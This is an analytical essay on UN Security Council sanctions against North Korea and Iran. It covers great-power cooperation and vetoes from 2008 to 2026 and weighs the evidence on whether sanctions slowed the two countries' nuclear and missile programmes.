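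The 2008 war in Georgia is the clearest case before 2022 of rivalry on another matter disrupting cooperation on sanctions. Russia blocked new sanctions on Iran for more than a year after the war. Yet in June 2009, just after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, Russia voted to widen the arms embargo on North Korea and create the Panel of Experts. Anger at Washington was enough for Russia to hold up sanctions it saw no urgent need for, but not enough to keep it from acting on a nuclear test.

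The effect of the Libya dispute is harder to judge. In March 2011 China and Russia abstained on a resolution that allowed force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Both governments felt deceived, and from October they vetoed several draft resolutions on Syria. Their grievance did not stop them from cooperating on North Korea, but North Korea did not test another nuclear weapon until February 2013. The lack of new UN sanctions on Iran may have had little to do with Libya, since resolution 1929 already contained about as much as China and Russia were willing to accept.

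The dispute over THAAD caused delay. In August 2016 the Council failed to agree on a statement about a North Korean missile launch because China wanted it to include a line aimed at missile defences. The Council then took 82 days to respond to North Korea's fifth nuclear test, in September, compared with 56 after the fourth and 23 after the third. Bargaining over the coal cap probably explains part of the delay. A year later China and South Korea were still quarrelling over THAAD, but the Council responded to the sixth test in eight days.

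### Why rivals keep issues apart

Diplomats call this practice compartmentalisation. Governments cooperate on one issue despite disputes over others, and do not use that cooperation as leverage in those disputes. Russia considered abandoning the practice in 2014. Days after Russia annexed Crimea, its chief negotiator on Iran, Sergei Ryabkov, warned that it might change its position in the nuclear talks in response to Western sanctions.

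The risk in such a threat is that the other side refuses and the cooperation ends. Suppose cooperation is worth C to a government, the concession it wants elsewhere is worth L, and the chance that its rival gives in is q. If it has to carry out a threat that fails, linking the two issues pays only when

q × (L + C) > C

A government might threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets a concession worth 50 on another issue, with a one-in-five chance of success. If cooperation is worth 20, the threat has an expected value of 0.2 × 70 = 14, so the government does better to keep the issues apart. If cooperation is worth only 5, the threat has an expected value of 0.2 × 55 = 11, so the government does better to link them, even though the quarrel is no more bitter.

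Russia had a lot to lose in 2014 by ending its cooperation on Iran. The talks reduced the risk of an American or Israeli attack close to its southern border, and a deal would bring it business. Putin lifted his ban on delivering the S-300 to Iran in April 2015, before the talks had finished. Russia did not carry out Ryabkov's threat. In July 2015 President Obama told The New York Times that Putin's government had compartmentalised "in a way that surprised me", and that December Russia took in about 11 tonnes of Iran's enriched uranium under the JCPOA.

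Russia again kept the issues separate in 2017, when it vetoed five drafts on Syria and voted for all four resolutions on North Korea. On 2 August President Trump signed a law tightening American sanctions on Russia, and Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said it amounted to a full-scale trade war. Three days later Russia voted to ban North Korea's coal exports.

### The double veto of May 2022

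North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The next day the United States announced it would propose new sanctions. The table lists the main provisions of the final draft, which appears in the UN Security Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022).

| Subject | Rule in force | Draft of May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
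| Crude oil sales to North Korea | 4 million barrels a year | 3 million |
| Refined oil products | 500,000 barrels a year | 375,000 |
| North Korean missiles | No ballistic missile launches | No launches of cruise missiles or other nuclear-capable systems either |
| North Korean exports | Bans on coal, textiles, seafood and other goods | Bans on mineral oils, waxes, clocks and watches as well |
| Tobacco sales to North Korea | No separate ban | Ban |
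| Buying computer services from North Korea | No separate ban | Ban |
| North Korean workers abroad | All to go home | Same rule, with a statement that it applies whatever visa they hold |
| Humanitarian aid | Exemptions case by case | Exemptions for whole categories of goods, and for pandemic relief as a package |

The draft would also have blacklisted the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers linked to the theft of more than $600 million in cryptocurrency that March. The visa clause would have made Russia's later practice of bringing in North Korean workers as students harder to defend.

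China and Russia had normally bargained over a text and then voted for it, but in 2022 they hardly bargained at all, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022). The United States negotiated with China first and sent a draft to the whole Council on 12 April. Two days later, at the first meeting on the draft, China and Russia said they did not support it, and they apparently skipped the last round of talks. The first draft halved the oil caps, but the United States settled for a cut of a quarter because some other members feared that halving them would hurt ordinary North Koreans.

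China and Russia said they would accept a presidential statement, which the Council adopts by consensus and which imposes no sanctions, but neither circulated a draft. According to the United Nations, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that the United States had already offered press statements, which are weaker, that year and had been told they could destabilise the peninsula.

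On 26 May 2022, a day after North Korea launched another intercontinental missile, China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on the country. The other thirteen Council members voted in favour. It was the Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022). Security Council Report counted two intercontinental launches in 2022 and the United States counted six, but either number met the condition for further measures in resolution 2397.

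Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that sanctions had failed to make the region safer since 2006 and mainly hurt ordinary people. He called it irresponsible to add more during the country's first acknowledged Covid-19 outbreak, and complained that the Council had never responded properly to North Korea's restraint in 2018 and 2019. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, blamed American "flip-flop" policies for the tension. Both also raised wider grievances. Nebenzia criticised AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Zhang criticised American cooperation on nuclear-powered submarines under the pact.

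The humanitarian objection was reasonable, but the veto also blocked the wider exemptions for aid. Kenya and Brazil voted for the draft despite their own doubts about sanctions. Kenya told the Council that long-running sanctions caused extensive suffering in North Korea and needed review, and Brazil shared the concern about sanctions that last indefinitely.

This was the first such veto partly because the United States chose to force a vote it knew it would lose. Earlier drafters had usually cut a text until China and Russia could accept it, or had not asked for a vote. In *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing draft resolutions accentuate divisions within the Council*, Sievers and Daws (2022) note a marked rise in divisive votes since 2000, especially since 2010, and attribute it partly to members being less willing to hide their disagreements. A lost vote had also become more useful,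 because under the General Assembly's new rule on debating vetoes, China and Russia had to defend theirs before all 193 member states on 8 June.

The Council had been inactive for much longer. Britain's ambassador pointed out that it had not responded to a North Korean weapons test for almost five years. China and Russia were not solely responsible, because President Trump had played down the short-range launches that North Korea resumed in 2019.

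### Which broke first, enforcement or unity?

Enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea broke down before Russia and China cast their public veto in May 2022. Smuggled fuel was already far above the cap in 2018, when the two countries first stopped the sanctions committee from declaring that the cap had been exceeded. In December 2019 they proposed easing the sanctions. In January 2022, a month before the invasion of Ukraine, they held up an American request to blacklist five North Koreans.

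The Council stayed united longest on monitoring. All fifteen members voted to renew the Panel of Experts in March 2022, a month into the war in Ukraine, and again in March 2023. Russia ended the panel only in 2024, after starting to buy North Korean shells.

The United States was the first permanent member to defect on Iran. It voted for resolution 2231 in 2015, then in 2018 left the deal that the resolution endorsed. Its withdrawal did more than any quarrel over Ukraine to divide the Council on Iran, because it led to Iran's breaches and then to snapback. The withdrawal explains less about North Korea, where China and Russia complained mainly about American policy in Korea.

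The collapse of American talks with North Korea fits the Korean timeline better. Trump and Kim met in Hanoi in February 2019 but could not agree on how much sanctions relief to exchange for how much disarmament. China and Russia had always said that sanctions were meant to support negotiations, and after Hanoi there were hardly any. According to the UN's record of the June 2022 debate, China said that Washington had returned to "maximum pressure" even though North Korea had blown up its test site.

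The relief draft came ten months after the Hanoi summit. It would have lifted the bans on North Korea's exports of seafood, textiles and statues, exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas from sanctions, and cancelled the order to send North Korean workers home. The United States called it premature. China and Russia circulated a revised version in October 2021 but never put it to a vote.

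The draft reflected the break more than it caused it, but it shows that the two countries had changed their policy more than two years before the invasion of Ukraine. Its timing also suggests that they wanted more than to revive diplomacy. They circulated it six days before the deadline for sending home workers, most of whom they employed.

By 2022, China and Russia had stopped supporting new sanctions on North Korea, mainly because they no longer feared an American attack on the country. Doubt that sanctions worked doesn't explain the change, because that doubt already existed in 2017. North Korea had by then been building bombs under UN sanctions for 11 years, and China and Russia still voted for four more rounds.

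The war in Ukraine probably made Russia's veto easier, since Western governments had few penalties left to threaten, but it does not explain China's. Russia's vote alone would have defeated the draft, and China could have abstained, as it did when Russia ended the panel in 2024. By voting no, China took on blame it could have avoided, which suggests it had its own objections.

The war in Ukraine may still have been the main reason cooperation ended. North Korea launched no intercontinental missile between November 2017 and early 2022, so nobody proposed major new sanctions in those years. China and Russia might have vetoed a sanctions draft in 2020, or they might have weakened it and voted for it, as they had before.

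In March 2022, Russia linked the war in Ukraine to the talks on reviving the JCPOA, delaying them by demanding guarantees that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran. It dropped the demand about ten days later, after saying it had received written assurances. Russia wanted a small concession and was likely to get it, which made the threat worth the risk.

### How the Iran dispute spread in 2026

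In 2026 the quarrel over Iran also disrupted the Council's work on other countries. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and several Arab states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf.

On 11 March the Council adopted resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on its Arab neighbours and its threats to shipping. Bahrain drafted the resolution and 136 countries sponsored it. Thirteen Council members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. A Russian draft that called on all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, failed with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. Security Council Report says that on 7 April China and Russia vetoed another Bahraini draft, which encouraged states to coordinate the protection of ships in the strait.

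The abstentions in March suggest that China and Russia did not want to defend attacks on Gulf states, with which both do business. But they would not let the Council endorse naval protection in the strait, perhaps because they feared, as in earlier negotiations, that Washington would treat an endorsement as permission to use force.

The dispute over the 1737 Committee has also left every other Council committee without a chair, but a disagreement over the Haiti committee held up the appointments first. According to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026), the United States apparently objected to Colombia as that committee's chair while the two countries' presidents were feuding. The disagreement over Iran became the main problem only after Colombia gave up its claim in December 2025. Council members also agreed late on the previous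 year's chairs, on 29 May 2025, three months before the E3 triggered snapback.

Colombia then proposed a compromise. Members would agree informally on a chair for the 1737 Committee on Iran, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would publish a list of all the other chairs. Britain, France and the United States accepted this, although they had strongly opposed separating Iran from the package. China and Russia apparently would not, because even one meeting would imply that the committee existed. On 19 August the elected members and the five due to join in 2027 publicly urged those still withholding agreement to end the record delay (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies*, 2026).

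Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran. Nebenzia complained more broadly that Western members refused to reconsider outdated sanctions, and named those on North Korea, Sudan, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

While the committees have no chairs, the Council's monthly presidents handle only urgent committee business. Sanctions committees don't receive briefings from their experts between reports, and the working group on children in armed conflict has a backlog of seven country reports. According to Security Council Report, some members apparently don't want the committees to work normally, because normal work would reduce the pressure for a deal.

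By early December the Council had also failed to choose a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. In Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026), Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and blamed the wider divisions among the major powers, two of which are involved in wars.

The Council is only partly paralysed. In May 2026 China briefed it on the North Korea committee's work, while refusing to circulate the Iran committee's report. On 30 November all fifteen members renewed the panel of experts on Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia, until the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026). They also extended the authority to intercept ships at sea to enforce those sanctions. China and Russia had fought to keep similar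 powers out of the resolutions on North Korea, but neither has a stake in protecting Al-Shabaab.

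## Did sanctions slow North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes?

UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. In the 20 years since the Council adopted resolution 1718, the country has carried out five more nuclear tests, built missiles that can reach anywhere in the United States and assembled, by the most common estimate, about 60 warheads. Whether sanctions slowed it down is harder to judge, because that depends on how far North Korea would have got without them.

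"Slowed" can also mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What one would need to know | What there is to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Later tests | When North Korea would otherwise have tested | Dates of tests and resolutions |
| Fewer weapons | How many it would have built | Estimates of warheads and bomb material |
| Worse weapons | How well they would have worked with free access to foreign parts | Failed tests, wreckage |
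| Higher cost | What the same goods cost an ordinary buyer | Trade figures, a few procurement cases |

Nobody can observe how fast North Korea would have built weapons without sanctions. Pakistan offers a rough comparison, since it is also a fairly poor country with a nuclear programme but has never faced comparable UN sanctions. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2026, an average of about six a year since its first test in 1998. North Korea's 60 warheads in 19 years average about three a year. North Korea may therefore have built at half Pakistan's speed, but Pakistan's economy is more than ten times as large, which could explain the whole difference. South Korea's defence minister gives a much higher figure for the North's arsenal, 80 to 120 warheads, or four to six a year. The comparison is therefore consistent with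 sanctions having had a large effect or none.

### Tests and resolutions

| Period | Nuclear tests | Long-range rockets and missiles | New UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | October 2006, May 2009 | Rockets in July 2006 and April 2009 | Arms, weapons technology, luxury goods |
| 2010–2015 | February 2013 | Rockets in April and December 2012 | More names, tighter rules on finance and cargo |
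| 2016–2017 | January and September 2016, September 2017 | A rocket in February 2016; three intercontinental missiles in 2017 | Coal, textiles, seafood, fuel, labour |
| 2018–2021 | None | None | None |
| 2022–2024 | None | More than a dozen intercontinental missiles | None |
| 2025–October 2026 | None | Intermediate-range missiles | None |

The gaps between the six nuclear tests were about 31, 45, 35, 8 and 12 months. Testing was fastest in the two years when the Council imposed its harshest measures. The dates show no sign of a delay, but they are not evidence that sanctions sped up the programme, because the Council was reacting to the tests.

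North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, but sanctions are probably not the main reason. In 2018 it announced that it had achieved its goals and needed no more tests. That is believable, since its last test had a yield of 100 to 370 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes an American intelligence finding that the country has restored its test site and could use it at any time. Fear of China's response may be holding it back, which would count as an effect of possible future sanctions.

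The break in intercontinental tests from 2018 to 2021 also had other causes, first the talks with President Trump and then the pandemic. Development evidently continued. North Korea launched a larger liquid-fuelled missile, the Hwasong-17, in 2022, then two solid-fuelled models, the Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024. Crews can fire a solid-fuelled missile with much less preparation, which leaves an enemy less time to find it. Engineers could hardly have designed these missiles in a few months, so much of the work must have been done during the years of strictest sanctions.

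North Korea has also continued to test shorter-range missiles. On 12 October 2026 it carried out its 16th ballistic missile launch of the year, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea reports test-firing of 'tactical' ballistic missile to improve weapons systems* (2026).

### How many warheads?

The most widely quoted warhead estimates come from one small group of researchers. Kristensen and Korda, who produce the SIPRI figure of 60, also co-wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean nuclear weapons 2024* (2024), which estimated about 50, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation. SIPRI's own series rose from 30 warheads in 2023 to 60 in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Part of that rise may reflect revised estimates rather than new warheads, because the federation described its 2024 estimate as not much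 different from those for 2021 and 2022.

In August 2026 President Trump said North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons, and a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that the general belief was 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The highest estimate, 150 warheads, comes from a think tank and is described in Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

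| Source | Date of estimate | Warheads | Bomb material for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | 2024 | About 50 | Up to 90 |
| Think tank quoted by Jung | November 2025 | Up to 150 | – |
| Kristensen and Korda (SIPRI) | January 2026 | About 60 | At least 90 |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | April 2026 | "A few dozen" | – |
| President Trump | August 2026 | 57 | – |
| Ahn Gyu-back | August 2026 | 80–120 | – |

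The estimates differ so much because analysts cannot count the warheads. They work out how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium North Korea has made, divide by the amount they think it uses in a bomb, and guess how much of the material it has turned into weapons. Plutonium is easier to estimate because it comes from one reactor at Yongbyon, which satellites can watch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the stock at 66 to 81 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, which gives eight to ten bombs, though a skilled designer can manage with less. Most of the material must therefore be uranium, which is hard to estimate because centrifuges run in ordinary-looking buildings and there are few outward signs of how many there are or how long they have been running.

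On 3 June 2026, North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports Kim's claim that capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Kim has reason to exaggerate, but IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that the layout in the pictures fitted a new building it had been monitoring at Yongbyon. Construction there began in December 2024, so North Korea built and equipped an enrichment plant in about 18 months while UN sanctions banned it from importing any machinery.

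VERTIC, a London research group that specialises in arms verification, estimates that North Korea's known enrichment plants could now make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would be enough for about 13 bombs a year, based on the IAEA's reference amount of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one uranium bomb. The estimate is of capacity rather than output, and it assumes that the centrifuges run almost continuously.

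These estimates are too imprecise to reveal a moderate slowdown. If North Korea has 60 warheads and sanctions cut its arsenal by a third, it would have had 90 without them. Estimates of its actual arsenal differ by more than those 30 warheads.

### What the sanctions cost the economy

The economic damage is easier to see. North Korea publishes no national accounts, but South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and by another 4.1% in 2018. The 2018 figure is better evidence of the sanctions' effect, since China's purchases from North Korea did not collapse until October 2017.

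The economic damage lasted for years. Output passed its 2017 level only in 2025, after three years of growth above 3%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Effect of North Korea-Russia Economic Cooperation" North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth* (2026). Moreover, 2017 had been a bad year. The pandemic border closure caused some of this damage. Even in 2025, recorded exports to all countries were only $470 million.

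Kim's behaviour in 2019 is stronger evidence that the sanctions hurt, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. At the Hanoi summit in February, he offered to dismantle the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. His foreign minister said that in return Kim wanted the United States to agree to lift the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. President Trump said that Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted. The two accounts are similar, since those five resolutions contained nearly all the restrictions on ordinary trade. The summit collapsed over how much each side would give up (Asharq Al-Awsat, *South Korea Military*, 2026).

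Kim offered North Korea's only known source of plutonium in exchange for sanctions relief, so the sanctions must have had a noticeable effect. But he asked for relief on coal, textiles and fuel, and did not ask the Council to lift its bans on weapons technology. Perhaps he knew that Washington would never agree to lift those bans. He may also have cared less about them because his engineers were getting what they needed.

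Giving up some sanctions at Hanoi might have slowed the programme more than keeping them did. North Korea's offer covered Yongbyon, which held the reactor and an enrichment plant and is now also the site of the new enrichment plant. But the offer apparently left out another enrichment site at Kangson, and North Korea could have built more elsewhere. It would also have been very hard for the United States to restore the sanctions if Kim had cheated, because China or Russia could have vetoed new ones. A temporary suspension that lapsed unless the Council renewed it could have dealt with this second problem.

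Kim now seems to need sanctions relief much less. Chatham House's *North Korea’s military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (2026) argues that Russian support lets him refuse limited American concessions and ask for more. In August 2026 Trump ordered a substantial cut in military exercises with South Korea and got nothing in return. In November Kim ignored an offer to meet and, days later, visited plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

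### Foreign parts and home-made weapons

Sanctions on technology should affect the weapons more directly than a ban on coal does. CSIS's *Technology Based Sanctions and North Korea’s Missile Program*, written in 2017 just after North Korea tested a new missile, cites research suggesting that sanctions made the country better at procurement, although it calls it natural to assume that they at least slow technical progress and raise the cost of buying parts. A plausible explanation is that riskier deals force the buyer to pay middlemen more, and the higher fees attract more capable middlemen, so the programme still gets its parts but at a higher price.

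Conflict Armament Research found more than 290 foreign electronic components in the remains of a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, in January 2024. Most came from companies based in the United States, and some dated from 2023. North Korea evidently could not make all its own electronics but could buy them abroad and fit them into a missile within about a year. Many such parts are cheap and have countless civilian uses, so a small trader can easily buy a few thousand.

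North Korea makes much of the rest itself. RUSI's *The Dubious Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* argues that even sanctions enforced by every country would therefore have had a limited effect. North Korea mines its own uranium and, judging by the new plant, can build centrifuges in large numbers. An import ban does the most harm early on, when a programme still depends on foreign machines and designs.

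Some evidence suggests that the weapons were worse than they might have been. According to Chatham House, Ukrainian sources said North Korean missiles at first landed one to three kilometres from their targets, but within 50 to 100 metres by early 2025. A test of a missile with several warheads apparently failed in June 2024. American military intelligence estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles, eight years after it first launched one. A shortage of foreign parts would explain these weaknesses, but so would inexperience or a decision to spend the money on shorter-range missiles.

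### Replacing the lost income

The argument for the export bans was that a government with less foreign currency can buy fewer weapons. That argument fails if the government replaces the lost money from other sources, which economists call substitution, or if it protects the weapons budget and imposes the cuts on everyone else.

Cryptocurrency theft is North Korea's most important new source of income. Hackers break into an exchange, a company that holds digital coins for customers, and send the coins to accounts they control. They then pass the coins through many other accounts to hide the trail, and brokers exchange them for ordinary money. Sometimes North Korea can spend the coins directly. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025), the MSMT found that North Korean officials used stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such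 as the dollar, in deals for military equipment and copper. Such payments need no bank, so they avoid the part of the financial system where American sanctions work best.

The US State Department put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to O'Kane's *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* gives the same total from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Arms sales to Russia may have brought in more. A South Korean institute estimated that weapons and troops earned North Korea $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion from August 2023 to December 2025, according to Ukrinform's *North Korea could have earned up to $14.4B from Russia's war*.

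The table sets these sums against the sales to China that North Korea lost.

| Item | Estimate per year | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Declared exports to China lost after 2017 | $2.3 billion | Smuggled coal made the real loss smaller, perhaps $1.75 billion in 2019 |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | $1.2 billion in 2024, over $2 billion in 2025 | How much is left after laundering |
| Overseas labour | $450–800 million in 2025 | The number of workers in China; most of this income is not new |
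| Arms and troops for Russia, full value | $3.2–6 billion | The number of shells and the price of each |
| Arms and troops, payments confirmed so far | $0.1–1.2 billion | Some payments are probably secret |

The cryptocurrency figure looks the most reliable, because anyone can check public transaction records to see how many coins left an exchange. But it measures the amount stolen, which differs from what Pyongyang could spend because brokers take a share, exchanges freeze some of the coins, and prices move before the thieves can sell. Investigators also have to work out who the thieves were. The income is erratic, too. One theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, made up about 70% of that year's total, and almost all of the $577 million that the tracing firm TRM Labs had counted for 2026 came from two attacks in April, according to crypto.news (2026).

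The ban on North Korean workers abroad mostly failed to take away the income they bring in, so labour is not really a replacement for income lost to sanctions. North Korea now earns about as much from these workers as the $500 million a year that the United States expected the ban to cost it, or somewhat more.

The arms figures are the least certain because they multiply a disputed number of shells by an assumed price. Another South Korean institute arrived at about $20 billion, according to NK News' *North Korea has earned estimated $20B from military support for Russia*, and the first institute found evidence of payment for only 4% to 19.6% of its total. The figures also look high for the size of North Korea's economy. Kyiv Post's *North Korea Made Billions Arming Russia for the Ukraine War, Report Says* quotes estimates of $17.2 billion and $25.3 billion for 2024. Income of $6 billion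 a year would be between a quarter and a third of that, and ought to show up as more than 3% or 4% growth. Selling old shells adds nothing to current production, however, and Russia has probably not yet paid for much of what it received, or has paid with things that economists do not count, such as military technology.

Trade figures give a rough lower limit for North Korea's hidden income. By South Korea's count, the North imported $2.66 billion of goods in 2025 and exported only $470 million. It had to cover the gap of about $2.2 billion, and stolen cryptocurrency and workers' wages alone could have covered nearly all of it.

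Most of the new money came late, though. Chainalysis puts the past decade's thefts at $6.7 billion, of which about $3.5 billion came before 2024, or less than half a billion a year. Large arms sales to Russia began only in 2023. So for about five years, North Korea had lost most of its export income and replaced only a small part of it.

Those five years are the best test of the idea that less money means fewer weapons, and they count against it. North Korea went on developing solid-fuelled missiles and, if Kim is to be believed, greatly increased its capacity to make bomb material. The most likely reason is that the government paid for weapons first. To illustrate with invented numbers, a government might earn 100 in foreign currency and spend 20 on weapons and 80 on civilian imports. If sanctions cut its income to 40, it could still spend 20 on weapons by reducing civilian imports to 20.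 It would have to cut weapons spending only if its income fell below 20.

Ordinary North Koreans suffer from such a choice. The World Food Programme estimates that 10.7 million people, or 40% of the population, are undernourished, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. Sanctions and the government's own economic policy are both causes. *Effect of sanctions on the DPRK*, a scholarly chapter on health care, found that sanctions had obstructed imports of medical equipment and the work of aid organisations, while the weapons programmes continued.

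### Why the assessments differ

Researchers disagree partly because they judge the sanctions by different aims. 38 North's *A New Framework for Assessing Sanctions Is Vital* (2020) said that specialists could not agree on what effects the sanctions were supposed to have. Hardly anyone disputes that they failed to disarm North Korea. The Hinrich Foundation's *The complicated truth about sanctions on North Korea* accepts that the sanctions missed their political goal but still regards the question of whether they failed as complicated. They may have had other uses, such as discouraging other countries from following North Korea's example, which would not show up in its warhead count.

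*Enforcement Gaps and Sanctions Resilience*, by Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy, gives North Korea's long economic isolation as one reason the "maximum pressure" campaign of 2017 to 2020 failed. Sanctions can take little from a country that trades little. That argument needs some qualification, because North Korea's exports to China were still valuable in 2017, and Kim wanted them back enough to offer the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange.

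Timing is the most persuasive explanation for the weak results. By the time the Council stopped the coal trade, North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests and launched two intercontinental missiles. Looking only at the years after 2017 therefore tests whether sanctions could reverse a programme, which is much harder than delaying one. But the programme was still unfinished. Since 2017 North Korea has developed solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and added an enrichment plant, and stricter enforcement might have delayed both.

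The best time to use sanctions to slow the uranium programme was probably before November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. Until then it was still building its first large enrichment plant and presumably needed more help from abroad. The Council banned coal exports almost seven years after the visit.

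## Did sanctions slow Iran's nuclear programme?

Iran's programme is much easier to measure than North Korea's because IAEA inspectors counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium from before the first UN sanctions until June 2025. Their figures suggest that UN import limits probably delayed Iran's more advanced centrifuges but did not stop it from building thousands of basic ones. The 2015 deal did much more to cut the programme back, until Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in 2019.

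The table gives stocks as the weight of uranium alone. The JCPOA allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin), which contains about 203 kg of uranium. The last column gives the estimated time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would take longer.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Time to material for one bomb |
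|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN sanctions grow stricter, 2006–2013** | | | | |
| 2006 | A few hundred, in a pilot plant | Almost none | Under 5% | – |
| Early 2012 | 9,504 running, others incomplete | About 3,000 kg | 20% | – |
| Late 2013 | About 19,000, roughly half of them running | About 5,000 kg | 20% | A few months |
| **Interim deal and JCPOA, 2013–2018** | | | | |
| 2016–2018 | About 6,100 | At most 203 kg | 3.67% | At least a year |
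| **US sanctions alone, 2018–2025** | | | | |
| June 2025 | Over 20,000 | 9,874.9 kg | 60% | Probably under a week |
| **Strikes and war, from June 2025** | | | | |
| Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 60% when last measured | Unclear |

The figures for June 2025 come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The estimates of time since 2016 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

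The number of centrifuges alone is a poor measure of Iran's nuclear progress. Iran had only slightly more centrifuges in 2025 than in 2013, but the time it needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb had fallen from a few months to less than a week. Many of the newer centrifuges enriched uranium faster, and Iran had already enriched some uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

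### What the import limits held up

Resolution 1929 created a Panel of Experts on Iran in 2010, separate from the one on North Korea. The panel's *Final Report* (2011) found that sanctions were constraining Iran's purchases and so slowing its nuclear and missile programmes. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012) claimed more narrowly that sanctions seemed to be slowing Iran's ability to expand "some aspects" of its nuclear work.

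A Russian and a Chinese expert signed both reports. The panel published its disagreements, as it did over an Iranian satellite launch, but the 2012 report records none about this finding. That makes the finding more credible than the same claim from a Western government.

The best evidence concerns the quality of Iran's centrifuges. By early 2012 Iran was running more than 9,500 of its first model, the IR-1, which enriches uranium slowly and often breaks down. Its more advanced models needed high-grade carbon fibre, which the panel believed Iran could not make. Iran installed its first advanced centrifuges in 2008, but four years later one of the two main types was still scarce.

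The panel suggested that difficulty with carbon-fibre parts might explain the delay, but so might problems of design and manufacture or shortages of other materials. Iran had also been slow before sanctions began. It obtained the designs for a more advanced centrifuge in 1994 and apparently decided to develop carbon-fibre parts only in 2002, four years before the first UN measures.

Any bottleneck was temporary. In early 2013, while every UN sanction was in force, Iran began installing an advanced centrifuge model in its main enrichment plant at Natanz. By 2025 it had three advanced types in its declared plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* notes that Iran made thousands of advanced centrifuges outside IAEA monitoring, so it is hard to tell when or how it solved its supply problem.

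Iran's efforts to buy valves for a heavy-water reactor at Arak show that export controls can delay a purchase without stopping it. Between 2007 and 2011 Iranian buyers tried to buy 1,767 valves, at first all from Germany. German export officials grew suspicious, so the buyers had some of the valves made in another country. According to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2013), 1,163 of the valves, about two-thirds, reportedly reached the Iranian company building the reactor. The authorities were more successful in Sweden, where two banks reported suspicious payments by a small company that was trying to buy 18 valves for Iran.

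The ban on selling uranium to Iran seems to have made no difference in these years. Iran had bought about 530 tonnes of uranium concentrate in the early 1980s and turned it into 371 tonnes of gas. By October 2011 it had fed only 15% of that gas into centrifuges. The 2011 panel, however, believed Iran was close to exhausting its supply, as BICOM, a British pro-Israel organisation, reported at the time. The ban would have mattered only if Iran had built the large fleet of power reactors it talked about.

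### Why growth under sanctions proves little

Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while the Council was tightening sanctions. The sanctions did not stop the programme, but it might have grown faster without them. As with North Korea's tests, the Council was reacting to the programme, so the timing alone cannot show whether sanctions slowed it.

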